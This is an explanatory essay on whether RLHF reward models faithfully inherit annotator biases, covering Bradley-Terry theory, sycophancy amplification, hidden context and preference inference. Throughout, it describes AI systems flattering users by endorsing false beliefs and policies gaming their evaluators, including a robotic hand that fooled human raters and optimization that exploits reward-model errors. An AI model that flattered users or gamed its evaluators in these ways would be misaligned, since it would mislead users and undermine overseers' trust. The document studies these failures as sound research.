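# Reward models as faithful compressions of their training preferences: whether annotator preferences represent what designers want

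## How a reward model learns from preferences, and the claim about its biases

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgments of its answers. People compare answers the model has written to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices, and the language model then trains on the reward model's scores instead of new human judgments. The method, which became widely known through ChatGPT, suits goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as a kind tone or a clear explanation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats RLHF as one part of post-training, which is everything developers do to a language model after it has learned to predict text. The other main parts are instruction tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results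 a program can check.

Reward models have well-known biases. Some score a long answer above a short one of the same quality, or an answer that agrees with the user above one that corrects a mistake. One explanation is that annotators (the people, or sometimes models, that choose between answers) prefer long and agreeable answers, and the reward model learns this preference from their choices. On this view, a reward model is a faithful compression of its training preferences, meaning that it condenses thousands of choices into one scoring function that reproduces their tendencies and adds none of its own. If that is right, a better learning algorithm would only reproduce the biases more exactly, and designers who dislike them need different training preferences.

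### From prompts to a policy

Designers first collect prompts, and a language model writes two or more answers to each. An annotator compares the answers. OpenAI's InstructGPT project of 2022 had annotators rank four to nine answers per prompt and turned each ranking into pairs, while Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale running from "A is far better" to "B is far better". Most developers then discard the strength of the preference and keep only which answer won. As Lambert points out, the winner need not be a good answer, because the annotator has only judged it better than the other, and both may be wrong.

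A reward model starts as a language model, called its base model, which has usually already been instruction-tuned. Developers add a small layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of an answer into a single number, the score. They then train the whole model on the preference data, commonly in one pass, since further passes tend to overfit.

What connects scores to choices is a statistical model from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that the chance of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between two scores. For a prompt $x$ and answers $A$ and $B$ with scores $r(x,A)$ and $r(x,B)$:

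$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Adding ten points to every score doesn't change the predicted choice rates, because the differences between scores stay the same. The formula can also be inverted to get the score difference from a choice rate $p$, which gives $\ln(p/(1-p))$. If annotators choose A over B 60% of the time, the difference is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. A rate of 50% gives zero, and 90% gives about 2.2.

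Training minimizes a loss that is small when the chosen answer $y_c$ outscores the rejected answer $y_r$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Suppose a hundred annotators compare the same two answers and sixty choose A. The average loss is lowest, at about 0.67, when A's score is 0.41 higher than B's, because the predicted preference rate then equals the observed 60%. With no score difference, the loss is 0.69. With a difference of 2, which implies that 88% of annotators prefer A, it rises to 0.93, because the forty choices of B then incur a large penalty. The core mathematical argument for faithful compression is that the loss penalizes exaggerating a preference as well as missing it. But the loss doesn't depend on why the sixty chose A. If they chose it because it was longer, training favors the same 0.41 difference as if they had chosen it because it was more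 accurate.

A reward model learns small biases in the same way. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which examines how an annotator's state while labelling shifts their judgment, gives the example of a pair whose choice rate moves from 0.50 to 0.53. By the conversion above, this creates a score difference of 0.12 where there was none. The difference hardly matters on one pair, but if the same shift recurs across a whole class of prompts, the favoured style of answer gains a consistent advantage. The example is a calculation, not a measurement, but it shows why averaging over more labels does not remove errors that all go in the same direction.

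Real preference data rarely has a hundred votes on one pair and often has only one, so the reward model has to learn from many different pairs which features preferred answers tend to have. The loss alone does not guarantee that it learns the right features, or that its scores make sense for answers unlike any in the data.

In the last stage, the policy (the language model that developers are training) writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Best-of-N is a simpler alternative that draws N answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy itself.

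### Three places where a bias can enter

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) groups the problems of RLHF by whether they arise in the human feedback, the reward model or the policy. If a finished chatbot writes answers much longer than its designers wanted, the cause could be in any of the three.

The annotators may have preferred length when the designers did not. This difference between the intended goals and the labels is the annotation gap, and it can arise even when annotators are careful. Casper and colleagues describe a case in which people judged a simulated robotic hand from flat images, and the hand learned to move between the viewer and the object instead of grasping it. The annotators could not see the difference, so they labeled the images by how the scene looked, although the designers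 wanted to know whether the hand had grasped the object.

The annotators may instead have been indifferent to length, and the reward model gives longer answers higher scores anyway. This is a learning gap, a difference between the labels and what the reward model rewards. It can arise when there is little data, when a feature such as length happens to accompany good answers, or when the base model already had the same bias.

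The third possibility requires only a mild tilt in the labels and no further error. Suppose annotators choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time, and a reward model learns exactly that preference, giving the longer answer a bonus of 0.41. Suppose also that half of the policy's answers are long and that the answers differ only in length. Best-of-4 will return a long answer whenever at least one of the four is long, which happens 94% of the time. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, but its size depends on the strength of the drift penalty, $\beta$. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) notes that the best achievable policy multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. With $\beta = 1$, the share of long answers rises from 50% to 60%, the annotators' own rate. With a weaker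 penalty, $\beta = 0.2$, it rises to 88%.

So a reward model can match its labels perfectly and still produce a policy far more biased than any annotator. Optimization can also push the policy toward outputs unlike any in the labeled data, where the reward model's scores mean little, which is one reason Ziegler and colleagues give for the penalty. The chatbot's long answers are therefore weak evidence about what the annotators liked. Finding the source of the length requires checking the labels and the scores separately.

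### A bug and an inherited bias

Two incidents from that same 2019 project show how different the causes of bad behaviour can be. Both are history by now. The researchers, at OpenAI, were fine-tuning GPT-2, a model with 774 million parameters that is tiny by present standards, and their annotators picked the best of four texts instead of the better of two. (The loss generalizes the Bradley–Terry one in the obvious way.)

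In one task the policy continued passages of fiction, and annotators were told to choose the most positive and happy continuation and to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. Then a change to the code flipped the sign of the reward. This alone would normally have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the drift penalty, so the policy still wrote natural language while it was trained to produce whatever the annotators liked least. It soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

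Nothing in the labels asked for this. They pointed the other way, and the remedy was to correct the code.

The other incident concerned summaries of news articles and Reddit posts. After training on 60,000 human comparisons, the policy became what Ziegler and colleagues call a "smart copier". It copied whole sentences from the source 98% of the time for news and 71% of the time for Reddit, while skipping greetings and other preamble. The instructions told annotators to penalize information that did not appear in the source, but did not mention copying. Copying is an easy way to satisfy that rule, and it made the summaries more accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and found 29 of the news summaries and 26 of the Reddit ones accurate, compared with 6 of 30 for each kind before fine-tuning.

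But accuracy does not fully explain why the annotators preferred the copied summaries. They preferred them even to human-written reference summaries, which the researchers judged accurate and better at conveying the overall message. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a shorter account for a general audience, suggests that annotators wanted to work fast, and that checking for copying is quicker than checking whether a summary is good.

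The strongest evidence comes from a baseline that used no reward model and simply copied the first three sentences of the source. Annotators chose it over the human-written summaries 97% of the time for Reddit posts and 89% for news, so the preference for copying was already present in their choices and did not originate in the learning algorithm. They also preferred the baseline to the trained policy, by 55% to 45% on Reddit and 60% to 40% on news, so it is hard to argue that optimization had pushed copying beyond what they would reward. This is one of the clearest cases of inherited bias in the early literature, because the software did what it was supposed to do and the result was still not what the designers wanted.

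When the researchers started from a model already trained on human-written summaries, the policy copied whole sentences only 30% of the time on news and 6% on Reddit. The annotators came from the same pool and had the same instructions, but they labelled different comparisons because the team gathered these during training. It seems that labels can introduce a bias without determining how much of it appears in the final policy.

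### The weak and the strong form of the claim

The claim that reward models get their biases from annotators has a weak form and a strong form. The weak form is that labels contain biases and reward models learn them. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert says that subtle, systematic biases "sail straight from the data into the model". The strong form is that labels are the only source. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) call this "Presumption 5", that the only preferences in the model are those "from the specifically collected training data". They don't endorse it, but list it as something common practice takes for granted, in order to ask what different base models might contribute.

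*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) contains the most explicit recent statement of the claim. Sycophancy here means endorsing a user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues write that their analysis suggests it acts as "a feature of the preference distribution rather than a failure" of reward modelling, and they describe a systematic tilt in a learned reward as a "statistical footprint" of the feedback. This is close to the strong form of the claim, but it covers only one bias. Their theorems also assume a reward model with unlimited data and capacity, which removes most of the learning gap. They acknowledge this and note that real reward models, with finite data and limited architectures, may behave differently.

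In their experiments, they used publicly available reward models to score answers that agreed with a user's mistake and answers that corrected it. The agreeing answers got the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This establishes that the reward models are biased, but not where the bias came from, because the comparison did not include the labels the models were trained on.

The two forms of the claim require different evidence. Supporting the weak form requires finding a bias both in the labels and in the scores of a reward model trained on them, preferably with an experiment that changes only the labels and checks whether the bias in the scores changes too. One solid case is enough to show that reward models can inherit biases from their labels. Refuting the weak form for a particular bias would require showing that the labels lack it, or that removing it from the labels leaves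 the scores unchanged.

The strong form is much easier to refute because it rules out any source of a reward model's biases other than its preference data. One good counterexample would be enough, such as a reward model with a preference that its labels lack, or one whose bias is clearly stronger than theirs. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports another kind of counterexample, in which two reward models share their preference data but differ in their biases because they began from different base models. No single experiment could confirm the strong form. Support would have to accumulate from biases that match those in the labels in direction and strength across many features and base models.

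It is also hard to decide what it means for a bias to be "in the labels". Longer answers often contain more useful content, so annotators who care only about content will choose the longer answer more often than not. If the reward model then rewards length itself, including padding, someone who simply counts the labels would conclude that it inherited the bias, but the annotators would probably disagree. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) measures how often a feature accompanies the chosen answer in 2,500 training examples, then collects both human and reward model choices on rewritten pairs that isolate the feature. If people are indifferent to padding in the rewritten pairs and the reward model is not, the strong form of the claim fails for length, even if the chosen answers in the training data tend to be longer.

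## What preference-learning theory guarantees and what it does not

Shapira and colleagues come closest to proving that reward models faithfully compress their training preferences. They trace a preference for agreement from annotators' choices into a reward model and then into a policy. The assumptions behind their theorems matter as much as the results, because a real reward model can depart from its labels if any of them fails.

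In one example prompt, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat if you don't exercise, and says they think it can. An answer can agree with this mistake or correct it. The theory links how often annotators choose the answer that agrees, how much higher the reward model scores it, and how much more often the trained policy produces it.

### From choice rates to a reward gap

In these theorems, unlimited data means training has access to the exact rate at which annotators would choose any answer over any other, and unlimited capacity means the reward model can give any answer any score. The population-optimal reward is the set of scores that minimizes the loss under these conditions.

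For a pair of answers with a true choice rate $p$ and a predicted rate $q$, the expected loss has two parts:

$$-p\ln q-(1-p)\ln(1-q)=H(p)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The entropy $H(p)$ reflects how unpredictable the annotators' choices are, and no reward model can reduce it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ measures the mismatch between the annotators' choice rate $p$ and the model's predicted rate $q$, and is zero only when they are equal. So if some set of scores reproduces every choice rate, those scores minimize the loss, and the only other minimizers are the same scores with a constant added to all of them.

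Reward scores can match annotators' choice rates only if those rates fit the Bradley–Terry model. If annotators choose A over B 60% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, the odds multiply under the model (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25), so they must choose A over C about 69% of the time. At any other rate, no set of scores can match all three rates.

Next, consider only mixed pairs, which contain one agreeing answer $y_1$ and one correcting answer $y_0$. Shapira and colleagues define a bias statistic as the average log-odds of choosing agreement in these pairs, weighting answers by how often the starting policy writes them:

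$$B(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\ln\frac{P(y_1\succ y_0\mid x)}{1-P(y_1\succ y_0\mid x)}\right]$$

Their Theorem 4 states that if the preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model, agreeing answers get a higher average score than correcting ones exactly when $B(x)$ is positive. The proof shows the stronger result that $B(x)$ equals the reward gap, which is the average score of agreeing answers minus that of correcting ones. If annotators choose agreement 60% of the time in every mixed pair, $B(x)$ and the gap are both 0.41.

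The theorem assumes that reward models are faithful, so it is not evidence that they are. With unlimited data, unlimited capacity and preferences that fit the model, the reward can reflect only the labels. The theorem does provide a way to calculate which bias a faithful reward model would inherit.

Theorem 5 drops the requirement that the preferences fit. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average difference between true and predicted choice rates on mixed pairs, and suppose all these rates lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. Then

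$$\text{reward gap}\;\geq\; B(x)-\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

If the rates lie between 10% and 90%, a label bias of 0.41 guarantees a positive gap only when the average error is below about 3.6 percentage points. If they lie between 1% and 99%, the error must be below 0.4 points. Shapira and colleagues state the result for the population-optimal reward, but the proof does not use that assumption. The inequality could therefore also be applied to an ordinary trained reward model, if someone measured its error on mixed pairs and knew the true choice rates.

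Without some such limit on the error, the reward gap can have the wrong sign. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers, *a* and *b* agreeing and *c* and *d* correcting, in which annotators usually choose *b* over *d*, *d* over *c*, and *c* over *b*. No set of scores can represent this cycle. The labels' bias statistic is +0.32, but the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward has a gap of −0.07, so it scores correction higher than agreement.

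### Why a majority for agreement is not enough

Even when the preferences do fit the model, counting which kind of answer wins more often can give the wrong sign. Suppose there are ten mixed pairs. In nine of them annotators choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time. In the tenth the agreeing answer is dangerous, and they reject it 99% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds are

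$$\frac{9\times 0.405-4.595}{10}\approx-0.09$$

The reward gap is therefore negative. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen at any win rate below 100% if the losses are large enough. An audit of preference data that reports only how often agreeing answers win does not measure the quantity in Theorem 4.

### What optimization does with the gap

The third step goes from the reward to the policy. Let $g$ be 1 for an answer that agrees and 0 for one that corrects, and let $k=1/\beta$ be the optimization strength, the reciprocal of the drift penalty. (Shapira and colleagues use $\beta$ for the strength itself.) For the best achievable policy,

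$$\text{agreement after}-\text{agreement before}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\left(g,\,e^{kr}\right)}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{kr}\right]}$$

where the covariance and the average run over answers from the starting policy. Because training reweights answers by $e^{kr}$, agreement becomes more common exactly when agreeing answers have larger weights on average than correcting ones.

In the simplest case, every answer that agrees with the user scores 0.41 more than every answer that corrects them, as long answers did in the earlier example. The odds of agreement then grow by a factor of $1.5^k$, which is 7.6 at strength 5, and agreement rises from 50% to the same 88%. The same reward has a smaller effect on a policy that rarely agreed to begin with, such as one that assigns high probability to the correct answer whatever the user believes. Agreement rises from 5% to 29%, or from 1% to 7%.

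The average gap determines whether agreement rises or falls only under weak optimization. Stronger optimization gives increasing weight to the highest-scoring answers in each group. In the ten-pair example, suppose the ten agreeing answers are equally common, all correcting answers have the same score, and the policy starts at 50% agreement. The average gap is slightly negative, and agreement falls slightly at an optimization strength of 0.05. At a strength of 1, agreement rises to 57% because the dangerous answer has almost disappeared and the nine mildly favoured ones remain. Shapira and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which agreement falls despite an average gap in its favour because a few correcting answers have very high scores.

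Best-of-N follows a similar rule but uses an answer's rank among the policy's possible answers instead of its score, so the size of the score gap doesn't matter. If answers differ only in whether they agree, a 51% preference for agreement affects best-of-N as much as a 99% preference.

Shapira and colleagues reason that optimization amplifies biases but does not create them, so the biases must come from the learned reward. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) reaches a different conclusion by examining the final policy rather than the change during training. Suppose users ask what to drink, 60% of annotators prefer the answer "tea" to "coffee", and the reward model represents this preference exactly. If the starting policy suggests coffee 90% of the time, training at strength 1 multiplies the odds of tea by 1.5, and the policy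 still suggests coffee 86% of the time. Training moved the policy toward the annotators' preference, as the covariance formula predicts, but most of the final bias came from the starting policy through the drift penalty.

This seems to be common in practice. For pairs of answers to the same prompt, Xiao and colleagues found that the starting versions of two language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, usually gave one answer nearly all the probability, while the reward models' preferences were much more even. They suspect this is because the answers differ in length, since a longer text has a lower probability. For most natural-looking text, they replaced the drift penalty with a term that rewards variety, which reduced the mismatch between policy and reward model by 29% to 41%. It makes sense for a policy to reproduce annotators' choice rates on a question about drinks, but if 40% of annotators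 choose a false answer to a factual question, designers don't want the policy to give that answer 40% of the time.

### What Shapira and colleagues measured

The experiments use prompts from SycophancyEval, a test set built on factual questions. In some prompts the user suggests a wrong answer, and in others the user doubts the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when instructed to support the user's view and 64 when instructed to put accuracy first. Three public reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, trained on human comparisons, then scored all 128 answers.

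All three reward models favoured agreement over correction on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and slightly more often when the user challenged the first answer. Correction scored higher on most prompts. The percentage is hard to interpret precisely because the two instructions may have changed the tone of the answers as well as their content, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for length or warmth. Some prompts also have no clear mistake to correct, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

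They then split the prompts by whether the reward model had favoured agreement or correction, and ran best-of-N with a different language model. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on the prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement and less sycophantic where it had favoured correction. This second language model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

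Some of this follows almost automatically, because the same reward model measured the tilt and selected the answers. The informative result is that an average gap measured on one model's answers predicted the direction for another model's answers, even though a few extreme scores could have reversed it. The experiments therefore support the step from reward to policy but leave the step from labels to reward untested.

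The same is true of a conjecture in the paper. Annotators may favour agreement because they share the user's mistaken belief, and this should be most common when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers. Shapira and colleagues predict that reward models trained on prompt writers' own labels will be more sycophantic than those trained on labels from independent annotators.

### A correction that leaves the labels alone

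Shapira and colleagues regard annotator bias as often infeasible to eliminate, so they propose changing the reward instead. On prompts with a false belief, training subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from the score of every agreeing answer. They derive the smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising:

$$\lambda=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{\text{average of } e^{kr} \text{ over agreeing answers}}{\text{average of } e^{kr} \text{ over correcting answers}}\right\}$$

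In the simple case above, $\lambda$ is 0.41, which cancels the bonus exactly and leaves the policy agreeing half the time. Among all policies that agree no more often than before, this one is closest to the result of ordinary RLHF. It does not reduce the sycophancy that the starting policy already had.

The penalty also needs a detector for answers that endorse the user's view and a way to recognize when that view is false. Both supply information about the intended goals that the labels did not contain. If the detector makes systematic errors, optimization can exploit those too. Shapira and colleagues did not test their correction, but Papadatos and Freedman (2024) had already tried something similar in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They trained a simple classifier to recognize sycophancy, subtracted its output from the reward, and found that best-of-N then selected less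 sycophantic answers. Experiments have yet to show whether the smallest sufficient penalty preserves more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder one.

### What a single score leaves out

The theory so far treats the choice rate as what a reward model should learn. But a choice rate measures how many annotators prefer an answer, not how much it matters to them. Suppose 60% of people gain one unit of benefit from answer A compared with answer B, and 40% lose three. On average, A makes people worse off by 0.6 units. If annotators choose what is better for themselves, 60% of the labels favour A, and the reward model scores A 0.41 higher than B. If the majority instead gains three units and the minority loses one, A is better by 1.4 units on average, but the labels are the same, so no learning algorithm can use them to distinguish the two cases.

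In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove a general version of this. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects the annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is, what instructions they had or how tired they were. In their example, a college admissions chatbot learns from customers, most of whom have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. RLHF therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, which spares the majority a small inconvenience but deprives low-income customers of information they need to afford college.

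When annotators differ, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by its average rate of winning against the others. This is because minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss makes each answer's predicted total of wins match its actual total, apart from a small term that keeps the scores finite. An answer's score therefore depends on how much it wins overall and may not reflect the result of a particular comparison.

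Suppose three answers appear in comparisons equally often. 60% of annotators rank them A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model scores B highest, although 60% of annotators prefer A to B. Without C, which is no one's first choice, A would have scored highest. So even with unlimited data and capacity, a reward model can rank a pair it was trained on in the opposite order to most of that pair's labels. The model was fitted only to the labels, but whoever chose which answers to compare also influenced the result. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) describes later work that reweights the comparisons in the loss so that near-copies of an answer can't distort the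 ranking in a similar way.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda ranking a reward model learns matches the ranking by average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. Ordinary carelessness may add such variation, but a minority with a strong interest in one type of answer does not.

One test of the theory used a public Anthropic dataset in which annotators labelled half the comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The reward model's input does not include which instruction applied. The test counted how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained on the helpfulness labels alone did so 52.4% of the time, and one trained on the harmlessness labels alone did so 3.7% of the time. But on ordinary requests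 the harmlessness model did no better than chance, picking the more helpful answer 49.5% of the time. The model trained on both sets scored the harmful answer higher on 25.1% of jailbreaks and picked the more helpful answer 68.2% of the time.

The failure came from pooling answers to two different questions as if they answered one, and neither group of annotators was at fault. As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues train the reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer, with a wider range where the labels conflict. In one version, judging each answer by the bottom of its range lowered the jailbreak rate to 13.4%, with helpfulness accuracy at 66.2%.

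### Can better labels recover intensity?

Oddly, inconsistent annotators help, because their inconsistency preserves some information about how strongly people prefer one answer. If the people in the earlier example, who gain one unit or lose three from A, choose with the randomness of the Bradley–Terry model, those who gain choose A 73% of the time and those who lose choose it only 5% of the time. A then wins 46% of comparisons, so B, the better answer, now wins the majority. If all the stakes are three times larger, nearly everyone chooses consistently, A wins 57%, and the information about intensity is mostly lost again.

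*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how much this can reduce average benefit in the worst case. If people pick the best possible answer over the worst 99.3% of the time, and each supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the average benefit achievable with full knowledge of what people want. When people choose very consistently, RLHF without a drift penalty has a worst-case loss at least about twice the unavoidable one. With a limit on drift, RLHF's worst-case loss can grow exponentially as choices become more consistent. These bounds come from specially constructed populations, so they show that the loss can be large but not that it usually is.

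Disagreement between people isn't even necessary. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, assume a single perfect annotator with unlimited time. Their problem arises because a policy can't always tell in advance which approach suits which question. Following their example, imagine a policy that has to use one approach for three questions:

| Approach | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total benefit | Borda points |
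|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |

An approach earns two Borda points for a first place and one for a second. C is nearly as good as the best approach every time and has the highest total quality, but it never comes first, so it earns at most one point each time and RLHF selects A. Zhao and colleagues argue that this may be why RLHF has done little for reasoning, where double-checking makes an answer slightly worse when it is unnecessary and much better when it is needed. They also prove that for any method that learns only from rankings, and any pretrained model, there is some goal on which the method falls short of the best possible result by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of approaches the model has.

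An obvious response is to use the strength of each preference. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trains reward models on graded labels and learns the thresholds between grades along with the scores. It also points out that the standard accuracy test can't show whether this works, because the test checks only the order of the responses, not how strongly one was preferred. Graded labels should help with a problem like the three questions, where one annotator uses one scale. They help less with the Pell Grant, unless high-income and low-income students mean the same thing by "much better".

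### Limited capacity and limited coverage

Assuming unlimited capacity also hides a type of error that doesn't come from the labels. When rewards can take any form, the Bradley–Terry reward gives one answer a higher score than another if every annotator prefers it. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that this guarantee fails when the reward has to be a weighted sum of fixed features. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarizes the construction, in which two answers have almost identical features and every annotator prefers the same one. The weights that best fit the other comparisons rank these two in the order no annotator prefers, and correcting it would worsen the fit to the other comparisons more than it would improve the fit to this one. Real reward models are much more flexible and adjust their features during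 training, so the theorem does not show that they make this error, only that minimizing the loss does not rule it out.

Poor coverage in the comparison data can cause errors even when the reward model has exactly the right form. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) assumes that the annotators' true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. The learned reward then converges on the true one as comparisons accumulate, but the paper bounds the average error over the kinds of difference that appear in the data, so an answer that annotators rarely compared with others can still have a badly wrong score.

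A reward model with a low average error can still produce a bad policy, because optimization will select a rarely compared answer if its score is far too high. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible answers where, at any sample size, picking the top-scoring answer yields on average at least 0.1 units of reward less than the best policy. If more is subtracted from an answer's score when the data contain less information about it, the shortfall shrinks towards zero as the data grow. They see the usual drift penalty as a rough version of this correction, since it keeps the policy near answers like those the annotators compared. A bias that enters this way is a learning gap. The policy may favour a strange kind of answer that no annotator liked, even though the reward model predicts the labels almost perfectly.

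Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that a policy can still learn arbitrarily slowly from a reward model that ranks every answer correctly, if that model gives the policy's likely answers nearly equal scores. The minimum training time grows with the inverse cube root of the variance in those scores, so a variance a thousand times smaller makes the minimum ten times longer. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a less accurate reward model with more widely spread scores sometimes led to better results than training directly on the true reward.

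Ranking accuracy also doesn't measure the size of a bias. Two reward models that both score agreement above correction get the same result on a ranking test, even if the gap is 0.1 in one and 1 in the other. Yet if a policy starts out agreeing half the time, optimization at strength 5 raises that to 62% with the first model and 99% with the second.

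## Why labels alone cannot show what designers want

A reward model could avoid every learning error described so far and still reward the wrong answers. Suppose it reproduces its annotators' choice rates exactly for every possible pair of answers. If, 60% of the time, the annotators choose an answer that agrees with a user's mistake over one that doesn't, the model scores the agreeing answer 0.41 higher. Designers who want the assistant to correct mistakes would call that a bias. But the labels look the same whether the annotators made an error or like agreement, so calling it a bias requires knowing or assuming something about which choice was right.

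### One set of choices, several explanations

Suppose annotators respond to two features of an answer: truth, which adds 1 to its appeal, and agreement with the user, which adds 1.41. When the user is wrong, annotators choose between a false answer that agrees with the user and a true answer that disagrees. The agreeing answer leads by 0.41 and wins 60% of the time. When the user is right, the agreeing answer is also true, so it leads by 2.41 and wins 92% of the time.

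At least three explanations predict exactly these rates:

| What annotators value | How they err | Agreement wins when the user is wrong | Agreement wins when the user is right | What they value more when the user is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth (1) and agreement (1.41) | Random slips only | 60% | 92% | Agreement, by 0.41 |
| Truth (1) | Flattery adds 1.41 to an answer's appeal | 60% | 92% | Correction, by 1 |
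| Falsehood (1) and disagreement (1.41) | They tend to pick what they value less | 60% | 92% | Correction, by 0.41 |

The last explanation is absurd, but the labels don't rule it out. More labels wouldn't help, because all three explanations predict the same choice in every possible comparison. An experiment with rewritten pairs, which change one feature at a time, could show that agreement itself affects annotators' choices, but not whether annotators who choose agreement are getting what they want or making a mistake.

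Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, $\pi = p(R)$. Their Theorem 1 states that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, since one can always define a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever the person wants.

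When a person's behaviour is the only evidence of what they want, any action an AI system takes on their behalf is a bad choice under some reward function that fits that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the loss, compared with the best possible action, can be at least half the worst loss any system could incur.

### Does the simplest explanation win?

Many theories fit any set of observations, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether this rule can exclude the theory that people secretly love falsehood. They measure complexity as the length of the shortest program that produces both the planner and the reward function.

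A program that specifies a person's planner and reward function needs only a small addition to produce their behaviour, by applying the planner to the reward function. So no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour it explains. Three strange explanations are hardly more complex than the behaviour, which puts them among the simplest available: the person wants nothing and follows a fixed rule, the person wants exactly what they do at each moment and always succeeds, or the person wants the opposite and always fails. Reversing both the goals and the planner takes only a few extra symbols, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposites.

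The result assumes a reasonable programming language, because someone could design a language in which any chosen explanation is short. It is also a conjecture that a sensible account of human goals is more complex than the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing to how much detail such an account would need. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to specify why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The problem of opposite goals doesn't depend on this conjecture.

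In the flattery example, choosing the simplest explanation would probably mean choosing the wrong one. The explanation that annotators value agreement is probably the shortest of the three, because it needs no separate theory of how flattery misleads people. Standard reward modelling adopts this explanation by default, because the Bradley–Terry model treats every consistent tendency as a preference and only the randomness as error. This is close to assuming that people want whatever they tend to choose.

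Yet people regularly judge each other's mistakes and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what goals are plausible and what counts as sensible reasoning. They hope that a few such assumptions, combined with enough data, would be enough to infer people's preferences. One such assumption might be that flattery can lead people to misjudge an answer.

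Asking annotators to explain their choices can help, but their explanations are also behaviour. Giving a considered explanation more weight than a quick choice requires a normative assumption, though one that is easy to defend. Designers can also supply outside information by writing a specification of how the assistant should behave.

### Doing better than the people who supply the data

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion in a post on what he calls the "easy goal inference problem". The problem is to find any reasonable approximation of what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. Christiano considered even this problem wide open.

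Christiano argues that a perfectly accurate model of a person would reproduce the person's mistakes too. To do better than the person, a system needs an error model that determines which behaviour to keep and which to discard. He calls this error model "the main affair", and designers cannot identify the right one by improving the system's predictions.

The usual accuracy test for reward models has the same problem. If annotators fall for flattery, a reward model that rewards flattery in the same way gets the highest expected score on new labels from those annotators, and one that corrects for flattery scores lower.

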